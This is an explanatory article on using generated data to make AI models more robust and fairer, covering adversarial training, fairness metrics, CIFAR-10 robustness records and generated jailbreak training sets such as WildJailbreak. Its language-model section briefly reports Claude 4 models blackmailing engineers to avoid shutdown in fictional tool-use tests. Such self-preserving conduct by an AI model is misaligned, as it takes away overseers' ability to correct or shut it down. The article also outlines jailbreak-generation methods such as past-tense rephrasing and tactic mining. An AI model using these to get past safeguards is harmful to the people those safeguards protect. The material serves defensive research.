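# Generated training data for making AI models more robust and fairer

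## What robustness, fairness and generated data mean

Generated training data, also called synthetic data, are examples, such as text or images, that an AI model (the generator) produces to train another model or a later version of itself. Developers use generators when the examples they want are rare or hard to collect, such as attacks that nobody has tried yet or photographs of people whom a dataset mostly leaves out. Much of this work aims to make models more robust or fairer. A robust model keeps giving correct answers when someone tampers with its inputs. Fairness has several competing definitions. Most compare a model's errors across groups of people, and one compares the model's answer about a person with the answer it would have given if that person had belonged to another group.

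### Learning from a sample

Training starts from a sample of *n* examples, each an input *x* (a photograph, a comment) with its correct answer *y*. A loss function *L* scores how wrong the model's answer is. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make the average loss over the sample as low as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

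Training gives every example the same weight, so a kind of case that makes up 1% of the sample gets 1% of the total weight, and a kind that never appears gets none. The model handles such a case according to what it learned from the other cases.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Most of the blond people were women, so a network can do well on average by associating blond hair with women. On new photographs, the network was right 94.8% of the time overall, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever group it handles worst, was 41.1%.

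Having few examples of the rare group hurt accuracy in two ways here. The network fitted its training pictures almost perfectly, with 99.9% accuracy even on the worst group, so it failed only on new faces. When the researchers limited this fitting with a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy on the rare group was just 40.4% even on the training pictures, while the average stayed above 95%. Worst-group accuracy on new photographs rose to 86.7% only when they combined the penalty with a different objective, lowering the loss of the worst group instead of the average, and average accuracy then fell to 93.5%.

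Language models have gaps of the same kind. In fictional test scenarios that involved software tools, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this largely to missing coverage. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that a model uses as an agent. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) gives a simpler example, in which a model may refuse an elaborate attack but comply with the same request rephrased in the past tense.

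### Training against the worst case

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model fail. For instance, changing a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference can make a classifier name the wrong object. Low average loss offers little protection against such inputs because they rarely appear in an ordinary sample.

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

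$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, *S* is the set of changes that the attacker may make to an input, and δ is one of them. For each example, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The trainer then picks the parameters θ that minimize the average of these worst-case losses over the data distribution *D*.

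Nobody can try every change, so Mądry and colleagues search step by step. The attack starts at a random point within the allowed range, calculates which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step, moves back inside the range if it has left it, and repeats. The trainer then updates the model on the altered picture with its original label. Each update changes the model, so the trainer has to run the attack again. If the worst-case loss ends up small for every input, no change in *S* can make the model misclassify a picture, though changes outside *S* still might.

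*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, measures robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Computing the exact share is infeasible for large networks, so *RobustBench* runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts the images that the classifier still gets right. A better attack might cause errors on some of those images, so every published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

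*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 models at this limit. The most robust one correctly classifies 93.6% of untouched pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on untouched pictures. So robustness comes with lower accuracy on untouched pictures, and even the most robust model misclassifies about a quarter of attacked ones.

Robustness has to be judged differently for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier should keep its label when the picture changes slightly, while a chat model should withhold harmful content however the user words the request. Hu and colleagues therefore treat prompts as triggers for bad output and do not require an altered prompt to keep its original meaning. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output the attacker wants.

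*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates are hard to compare. Some studies draw one response per harmful request, while others draw hundreds and count a success if any of them is harmful. A request that works 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries. The judge that decides what counts as harmful, often another model, also makes errors. In one constructed case, two systems each yield to half of all attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions on the two. Comparing attack success rates is therefore meaningful only if the number of tries and the judge's errors match.

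### Measuring fairness

Average accuracy can hide a large difference in accuracy between groups. For example, a hypothetical bank might use a model to predict which of 1,000 loan applicants will repay, and approve those predicted to repay.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 450 | 20 | 470 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 432 | 10 | 442 |
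| Would default | 450 | 80 | 530 |
| Would default, and the model refuses | 432 | 78 | 510 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 88% | 95.2% |
| Share of repayers approved | 96% | 50% | 94% |

The model is right 95.2% of the time. But an applicant who would repay has a 96% chance of approval in the larger group and an even chance in the smaller one. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that these two shares, the true positive rates, should be equal. The distance between them is the equal-opportunity gap. With *Y* = 1 for people who would repay and *Ŷ* = 1 for people whom the model approves, it is

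$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\ \text{larger}) - P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\ \text{smaller})\big| = |0.96-0.50| = 0.46$$

Worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined. For the applicants, it is 88% with two groups but 50% when each group is also divided by outcome, as Sagawa and colleagues divided faces by both sex and hair colour.

Approving the ten people whom the model wrongly refuses would raise average accuracy by only one point, to 96.2%, so a training procedure that lowers average loss gains little by correcting these errors. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) explains how the errors arise. It splits the data into four cells, one for each combination of group and outcome. When the smaller group has few positives, training fits the line between "approve" and "refuse" mainly to the other three cells, and some of those positives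 can fall on the "refuse" side. Collecting more data in the same proportions may not help.

An older criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates for both groups. A perfect model would fail it here, because it would approve 50% of one group and 20% of the other. The perfect model satisfies equal opportunity, but that criterion treats the recorded outcomes as correct, which is a weakness where the records come from unequal treatment. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, and a model can satisfy equal opportunity on that data while leaving the unfairness in place.

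Their alternative looks at one person at a time. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same in a world where that person had belonged to another group. Formally, for a person with observed features *x* and protected attribute *a*, and for every other value *a′* and possible prediction *y*,

$$P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)=P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)$$

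*U* stands for the background facts about the person that the attribute does not cause. The arrow means setting the attribute to a given value and letting everything that depends on it change too.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by colour overcharges that race, even though it never considers race. If a driver's race were different but their aggression were the same, the car's colour might change, and the premium with it. Leaving out the protected attribute is therefore not enough to ensure fairness. Applying this definition requires a causal model of what influences what, and the data alone seldom show which model is right. The loan table is enough to calculate the equal-opportunity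 gap, but not to judge fairness by this definition.

### Generators and what their output is for

Mathematically, a generator is a probability distribution from which one can draw new examples. Ma and colleagues use a separate generator for each of their four cells and describe its quality by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the real and the generated distribution give to any event. The distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If 10% of real blond men wear glasses and 25% of generated ones do, it is at least 0.15. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if the loss never exceeds *M* and the distance averages at most ε, the worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from that on real ones by at most 2*M*ε. They assume ε and do not measure it. A model trained on generated data can also pick up the generator's flaws.

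Developers put generated examples to three main uses.

One use of generated data is to supply attacks to train on. Suppose a chat model refuses to help build a phishing website. A generator can rewrite that request as a question about how people used to build such sites, and the trainer pairs the new prompt with a refusal. Hu and colleagues start from a harmful answer and have the generator write prompts that would plausibly lead to it.

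Generated data can also break a link between a group and an outcome. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. It pairs a sentence such as "The doctor ran because he is late" with a counterfactual copy that uses "she", and keeps the answer that the pronoun means the doctor. Once every sentence has such a copy, gender no longer helps to predict the answer. This method, called counterfactual data augmentation, needed only a word list. Harder swaps need a generator, as when "Christians go to church" has to become "Jews go to temple". Adding examples of a rare combination of group and outcome can serve the same purpose. For example, the bank could train on generated applicants from the smaller group who repay their loans.

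Generated texts can also teach values. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write openly fictional stories about an AI that acts in line with the document describing Anthropic's intended character for Claude, and then trained on the stories as ordinary text. The stories don't come with a question and a correct answer, whereas an attack prompt or a gender-swapped sentence always comes with the response the model should give. The model learns to predict the text of the stories, and the developers hope that this shifts its picture of how an AI behaves.

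### The worst change and the named change

Attack data and counterfactual pairs both rely on the requirement that a model's output should stay the same when a part of the input that is irrelevant to the right answer changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls this *counterfactual invariance* and gives the example of a restaurant review, where changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment. Similarly, adding faint noise to a photograph should not change its label, and a model that refuses a harmful request should still refuse it when the tense changes.

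Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) explicitly connect fairness to robustness in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, treating counterfactual examples as a subset of adversarial ones. Their toxicity classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They tested a remedy from robustness research, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the model's scores for a comment and for the same comment with a different identity term.

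The penalty, however, averages over swaps from a fixed list of identity words, whereas the min-max formula takes the maximum over every change the attacker may make. An attacker searches for the change that hurts a given model most. A fairness test uses changes chosen in advance, so a model that passes may still fail on others. Garg and colleagues trained with 35 identity words and held back 12, and the penalty helped much less on the words they held back. On non-toxic comments, their strongest penalty cut the average difference in the model's output between comments that differ only in the identity word from 0.140 to 0.002 for the training words, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for the others.

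Someone also has to decide which changes are irrelevant. The limit of 8/255 is small enough that the picture should still show the same object, but swapping a word in a comment can change the correct answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that gives both the same score is wrong about one of them. Garg and colleagues checked 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught and the strongly penalised one missed. One author judged that the swap should have changed the answer in 27 of them.

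## Why generated images improve adversarial training

A network can learn to resist attacks on its training pictures and still fail when new ones are attacked. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all of its training pictures correctly even under attack. On new pictures, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% of the time under attack. It had learned to recognise the objects, but its resistance to attack did not carry over. The researchers suspected that the dataset was too small, and generated pictures have since become a standard way to enlarge it.

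### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues backed this suspicion with a proof about very simple data. Each picture is a list of *d* numbers and belongs to one of two classes, one centred at a point μ and the other at −μ. It equals its class's centre plus random noise. The numbers in μ have a typical size of 1, while the noise on each has a standard deviation σ of up to about *d*^(1/4), so for large *d* the noise in any single number can be much larger than the signal.

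One labelled example is still enough for ordinary learning. Given a picture *x* with label *y* (+1 or −1), the classifier uses the weights *w* = *yx* and labels each new picture by the sign of its weighted sum. With high probability, it misclassifies at most 1% of new pictures, because the signals in the *d* numbers add up to about *d* while most of the noise cancels.

Now let an attacker change every number by up to ε. The best attack pushes each number against the sign of its weight, which shifts the sum by ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w_d*|). Weights that come from one example are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is roughly εσ*d*, and it overwhelms the signal once ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging *n* examples shrinks the noise in the weights to σ/√*n*. The attack then fails if εσ/√*n* is small, and with σ near *d*^(1/4) that requires about

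$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples, up to a constant. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs more examples than ordinary learning by a factor that grows like √*d*. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which would make √*d* about 55, though real pictures are not two round clouds of points and the figure only gives a sense of scale.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, any learning method, however sophisticated, has an expected error close to 50% under attack, which is about the same as guessing.

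How many extra examples robust training needs depends on the data. If every pixel value in an image is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two. This removes small changes, so a few examples are enough again. This may explain why networks reached about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are almost all black or white, when they were still below 50% on CIFAR-10.

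Extra data can also widen the gap in accuracy on untouched pictures between a robust model and an ordinary one, as Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for similar simple models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), concludes that extra data can either help or hurt a robust model's accuracy on these pictures. Neither result contradicts Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, which is about accuracy under attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments below, both kinds of accuracy went up.

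The extra examples need no human labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts. A model that fails under attack either misclassifies the untouched picture or changes its answer when the attacker alters it, so

$$P(\text{wrong under attack}) \le P(\text{wrong on the untouched picture}) + P(\text{attack changes the answer})$$

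The last term compares the model's answers only with each other, so a trainer can lower it using unlabelled pictures. Several groups did this with real pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose sharply. The collection's owners later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, which gave researchers another reason to try generators.

### The recipe

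Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out the basic procedure, and later work has varied the details.

1. Train a generator on the original training pictures and nothing else. For CIFAR-10 there are 50,000 of them. The generators that work best are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in small steps.
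2. Draw new pictures from the generator, usually between one million and several hundred million.
3. Label them. Gowal and colleagues used an ordinary, non-robust classifier trained on the same originals, which was right on 95.68% of test pictures. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, instead asked the generator for a picture of a given class and took that class as the label.
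4. Filter them. To get one million pictures, Wang and colleagues drew five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% in each class. For larger sets they skipped this step.
5. Mix them with the originals in every training batch. Wang and colleagues used 30% originals with one million generated pictures and 20% with more.
6. Run adversarial training on the mixture, attacking real and generated pictures alike.

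The generator in this recipe never produces an attack. It supplies ordinary pictures, and the trainer computes the attack on each one during step 6. The objective is the min-max formula applied to two sources of data at once:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{originals}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{generator}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,f(x))\Big]$$

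Here *f* is the ordinary classifier that supplies the labels and α is the weight on the original pictures.

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack on every picture takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) also reports that Gowal and colleagues used more than 99 GPU-days to generate 100 million pictures. But using more generated pictures doesn't have to make training longer. Wang and colleagues counted 50,000 pictures as one pass whatever the size of the generated set, so with 30% originals each pass used 15,000 real and 35,000 generated pictures.

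### The record on CIFAR-10

Unless stated otherwise, the figures in this section are for attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the usual limit. Before generated data was used, the best model trained only on the original images had a robust accuracy of 57.14%.

In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) reached 60.6% with images from a diffusion model, compared with 59.53% for an earlier model that used extra real images. The two models used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggested that generated images might replace real ones. Gowal and colleagues provide a tighter comparison, using the same architecture throughout. It scored 57.14% without extra data, 65.87% with extra real images, 63.58% with one million generated images, and 66.10% with 100 million generated images and longer training.

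Wang and colleagues kept almost the same procedure but used a newer diffusion model. With one million pictures, robust accuracy rose from 64.20% to 65.54% in half as many training passes. With 50 million pictures and a much longer training run, it reached 70.69%. Under a different limit, which caps the combined size of the pixel changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) at 128/255, their best model reached 84.86% robust accuracy.

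Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record to 73.71% with a larger network and 500 million training samples. They also tried to work out where such gains would end. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes from seven versions of generators, some deliberately poor, and fitted formulas to the results. One of these was

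$$\text{loss}(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the network and *D* the number of generated pictures. *E* is the loss that remains however large both become. *B* and *E* depend on how good the generator is. Even for a perfect generator and unlimited size, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of the time. Their record model took a little over 10²¹.

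The fits also implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%.

To see why accuracy would stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best model got wrong under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified these pictures. On average, the three people named the original class for about 64% of them. If they would also have got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

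In 727 of the pictures, the attack seemed to have spoiled the image itself. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the 727, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had drawn something like an object of another class. A limit of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve a picture's content, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Without these 727 pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The exact ceiling is uncertain because there were only three judges, all from the research team, but some of the errors that *RobustBench* counts are clearly due to spoiled images rather than the model.

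The latest improvement, to the current record of 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison, came from *MeanSparse* (2024) without additional data. The method takes a trained robust network, in this case the one from Bartoldson and colleagues, and removes small deviations of its internal features from their average, so that small changes to the input have less effect.

| | Correct on untouched pictures | Correct under attack |
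|---|---|---|
| Best model without extra pictures (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse* | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Accuracy on unaltered images rose by eight points over the same period, so generated data has made models more robust while also reducing the accuracy they lose on these images. Ordinary models are still more accurate on them.

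On ImageNet, a much larger set of everyday photographs, the early gains were small. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30% at a limit of 4/255. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports larger gains at the same limit. Adding four million generated pictures to the training of two networks raised robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% for one and from 51.62% to 54.88% for the other.

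Huang and colleagues' main contribution is a second use for the diffusion model. During training, the classifier receives an attacked picture, while a frozen diffusion model receives the untouched version with a little noise added. An extra loss term trains the classifier to match its internal features to the diffusion model's. On CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated pictures, this raised one network's accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% under attack, and from 94.35% to 95.13% on untouched pictures. That is below the record, but it adds to the gain from generated data. The ImageNet networks also improved, to 56.42% and 55.53%.

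### Where the benefit comes from

The generator was trained on only the 50,000 original pictures, so its output contains no new observations. Yet Sehwag and colleagues found that a small network trained only on one million pictures from a diffusion model had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for the same network trained on the 50,000 originals. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% with generated pictures alone, beating the previous record, which had used a mixture of real and generated ones.

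Generated images help partly because adversarial training mainly lacks enough different pictures around which the model can learn to keep its predictions constant. An ordinary classifier learns what objects look like well enough from 50,000 pictures. Under the split that Zhai and colleagues proposed, learning to keep predictions constant requires only plausible pictures, which a generator can supply. The recipe extends what the ordinary classifier has already learned to the neighbourhoods of millions of new images.

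Gowal and colleagues turned this idea into conditions under which training on generated data would work as well as training on the true distribution. For a network of unlimited size there are three:

- The ordinary classifier labels every realistic picture correctly.
- The generator never produces a picture that happens to be an adversarial example for that classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing pictures from every region of the realistic ones.

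The generator does not have to get the proportions of different images right when the network being trained has enough capacity. For a network of limited size, however, the generated distribution should match the true one, because learning unrealistic images would use capacity the network needs for realistic ones.

None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, but the method tolerates a good deal of error. When Gowal and colleagues labelled the generated images with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, their large network still reached 59.83% robust accuracy, above the earlier 57.14%. They also tried images drawn from a simple bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class, which look like coloured blurs. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points with a mixture of 80% originals and 20% blurs, but fell when blurs made up more than half.

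A related explanation is that generated pictures prevent memorisation. In adversarial training on a small dataset, accuracy under attack on new pictures often starts to fall partway through, while the loss on the training pictures keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained with pictures from their newer diffusion model. This fits the first experiment of Schmidt and colleagues, in which the network had almost perfect robustness on its training set and less than half that on new pictures.

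Trainers have long enlarged datasets by cropping, flipping or blending images, but anything beyond random flips and crops has done little for robustness. Images from a diffusion model help more because they fill in gaps between the originals, whereas blended images stay near them. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 blended images and looked for the nearest neighbour of each among training images, test images and the other blends. For 90% of them, it was a training image. For images from a diffusion model, the nearest neighbour was a training image 29.3% of the time and a test image 29.2% of the time, so they lie as close to real images the model has never seen as to those it trained on.

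How the generator fills those gaps depends on its design and training objective, and this is arguably the one thing it adds. Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model in their method with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy pictures instead of cleaning them up. Robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, which was worse than leaving the extra term out. This is only indirect evidence that the training objective matters here, because the experiment concerns internal features and not generated pictures.

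The choice of generator matters. Sehwag and colleagues trained the same small network on pictures from each of seven generators, without any real pictures. Robust accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%, with the diffusion model highest, and six of the seven generators did worse than the 50,000 real pictures. In a separate test on a larger network, adding pictures from a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator trained to fool a detector, lowered robust accuracy from 53.1% to 52.5%. Gowal and colleagues improved robustness with such generators after tuning the share of real pictures for each one, so some of the harm probably comes from a poor ratio of real to generated pictures.

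The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of picture quality, is a poor guide to which generator will help. It compares the statistics of real and generated pictures as a vision network represents them, and lower is better. In both studies the diffusion model had a slightly worse FID than the best rival but led to more robust classifiers. Sehwag and colleagues proposed a different test, in which they trained detectors to tell real pictures from generated ones while an attacker altered both, and measured how quickly the detectors' accuracy fell as the attacker's limit grew. A quick fall means the two kinds of picture are only a small change apart. This measure ranked all seven generators correctly.

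Generated examples may improve robustness more when they are easier to tell apart than real ones. Ouyang and colleagues returned to the model with two classes centred at μ and −μ and asked which generated distribution gives the most robust linear classifier when the supply of generated examples is very large. The best centre was *c*(μ − ε**1**), where **1** is a list of ones. Subtracting ε**1** reduces each number in μ by the amount that the attacker can change it, and a larger *c* moves the classes further apart, which lowers the error under attack. The filter that Wang and colleagues used, which keeps the pictures that an ordinary classifier scores highest, may help for the same reason.

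Huang and colleagues also doubt that picture quality is the main cause. They measured how many independent directions in its internal features a network needed to keep 99% of its accuracy. Generated data lowered this number from 14 to 11, which they connect with an earlier observation that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues, however, found that better FID scores went with lower loss at every level of computation. Most of their datasets came from a single diffusion model run with more or fewer steps, where a bad score means visibly worse pictures. Quality probably matters up to a point, beyond which other properties matter more. The explanation based on practice and memorisation currently has the most support, but no experiment has yet measured how much each factor contributes.

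### What closeness to the truth guarantees

If a generator is close to the true distribution, how far can the loss on generated data mislead? The 2*M*ε bound that Hu and colleagues use for prompts holds for any kind of data, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Write *p*(*z*) for the true probability of an example *z*, *q*(*z*) for its probability under the generator, and ℓ(*z*) for the model's loss on it. The loss can be the worst-case loss under attack, provided its size never exceeds *M*. Then

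$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\big|=\Big|\sum_z \ell(z)\,\big(p(z)-q(z)\big)\Big|\le M\sum_z|p(z)-q(z)|$$

The last sum is twice the total variation distance. To see this, let *A* be the set of examples that are more likely in reality than under the generator. No other event has a larger gap in probability between the two, so *p*(*A*) − *q*(*A*) is the total variation distance. Both distributions add up to 1, so whatever the generator is missing inside *A* it must have in excess outside. Each side contributes the same amount to the sum. If the distance is at most ε (a different ε from the attacker's limit above), then

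$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

When the loss lies between 0 and *M*, as it usually does, subtracting *M*/2 from it leaves the difference unchanged and tightens the bound to *M*ε.

The bound holds for every model at once, including one chosen because it does well on generated data. Suppose a trainer finds the model with the lowest possible loss on the generator's distribution. Its true loss is at most 2*M*ε above its generated loss. Its generated loss is no higher than that of the model with the lowest true loss, which is at most 2*M*ε above that model's true loss. So training on the generator's distribution instead of the real one raises the true loss by at most 4*M*ε.

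For images, though, the guarantee is almost useless. Sehwag and colleagues found that even a four-layer network could tell real images from generated ones with nearly 100% accuracy, for every generator they tried. With equal numbers of both, a detector can be right at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time, so ε must be close to 1. The generated images look right to a person but contain faint statistical traces, and total variation distance can be near its maximum even when the differences are faint.

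Sehwag and colleagues therefore proved a bound using a distance between the real and generated distributions that invisible traces barely increase. This distance is the average change needed to turn generated pictures into real pictures of the same class. They define a classifier's robustness as the average distance from a picture to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's robustness on real pictures can differ from its robustness on generated ones by at most the distance between the distributions. This is because if a generated picture lies a distance *r* from the nearest error, and a real picture of the same class lies a distance *s* from the generated one, then the real picture is at least *r* − *s* from any error.

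Both bounds concern averages, which can hide poor performance on one group. Suppose 5% of real pictures show some group, and the generator reproduces the other 95% perfectly but never produces pictures of this group. The event "the picture shows the group" has probability 0.05 in reality and 0 under the generator. No event has a larger gap between its two probabilities, so ε = 0.05. Each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, so *M* = 1. Suppose also that the trained model errs on 4% of ordinary pictures and on every picture of the group.

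| | Share of real pictures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that the generator can draw | 95% | 4% |
| The omitted group | 5% | 100% |
| All real pictures | 100% | 8.8% |
| All generated pictures | | 4% |

The model is wrong about every member of the group, though its overall error of 8.8% may look acceptable. The error rates on real and generated pictures differ by 4.8 points, which is within both the general bound of 10 points and the tighter bound of 5. Neither bound could rule out this failure, because a group that makes up 5% of the data can add at most 5 points to the average error, even if the model is always wrong about it. The bounds would be useful for the group only if ε were much smaller than the group's share of the data.

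Keeping the original pictures in the mixture reduces the problem. With 30% originals, the group would make up 1.5% of the training examples, compared with 5% if all were originals and none if all were generated. An experiment by Gowal and colleagues suggests that even a small share can matter. They treated the output of one generator as reality and trained on a mixture of 99% coloured blurs and 1% "real" pictures, varying how many classes the real pictures covered from none to all ten. Robust accuracy rose as the 1% covered more classes. Large networks gained far more than small ones, and with all ten classes covered the largest was 17.37 points ahead of the smallest.

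### Uneven robustness across classes

Adversarial training can also leave some classes much less robust than others, even when every class has the same amount of training data. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes, yet robust accuracy differs widely between them. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) presents a method designed to shrink these differences by giving more weight during training to the classes the model handles worst. Its results on one standard network were as follows.

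| | Average over classes | Worst class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched pictures | 83.89% | 73.10% | 10.8 points |
| Under attack | 50.16% | 33.40% | 16.8 points |

Even with a method built for fairness, the model misclassifies two out of three attacked images in its worst class. The competing methods in the same comparison scored at least 3.1 points lower in that class. Accuracy probably varies between classes because some resemble each other more than others do, which makes it easier for a small change to an image to cause the model to confuse them.

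The usual recipe for generated data gives no extra help to the classes that are hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues keep the same share of generated images in every class. The records on CIFAR-10 are averages over all ten classes, so a rise from 57% to 75% could have come mostly from the classes that were already easy to defend.

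## Generated attacks for training language models

Generators used to train language models usually write the attacks, whereas those used to train image classifiers supply ordinary pictures. A chat model should withhold harmful content however the user words the request, so small changes to the prompts in a dataset cover only a fraction of the possible attacks. Training therefore requires many widely different prompts.

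The model also has to keep answering harmless requests. A model that refused everything would never produce harmful content, so training that only rewards refusals can easily make a model useless. Most of the methods below try to prevent this, for example by including ordinary conversations in the training data.

### From test prompts to training data

Developers first used model-written attacks for testing. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can write varied prompts for red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. Training takes many more prompts than testing, and each prompt must be paired with a response for the model to learn.

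*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a public training set of 262,000 generated prompts with responses. Its makers produced the attacks in four steps.

1. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 direct harmful requests in 13 risk categories, and GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each.
2. GPT-4 read about 17,000 prompts with which real users had got past chatbots' safeguards. It extracted 105,000 tactics, which fell into about 5,700 distinct groups.
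3. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, rewrote the direct requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each.
4. Two classifiers removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. This left 82,728 attacks, each paired with the refusal of the original request.

The rest of the set consists of harmless prompts that look like harmful requests or attacks, paired with helpful answers. These examples are meant to limit over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

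The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on a mix of 200,000 of these pairs and 300,000 ordinary examples. They then left out parts of the safety data to see what effect each part had. The table gives attack success rates.

| Safety data in training | Direct harmful requests | WildJailbreak's own test attacks | Human-written attacks from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
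| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Attacks only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

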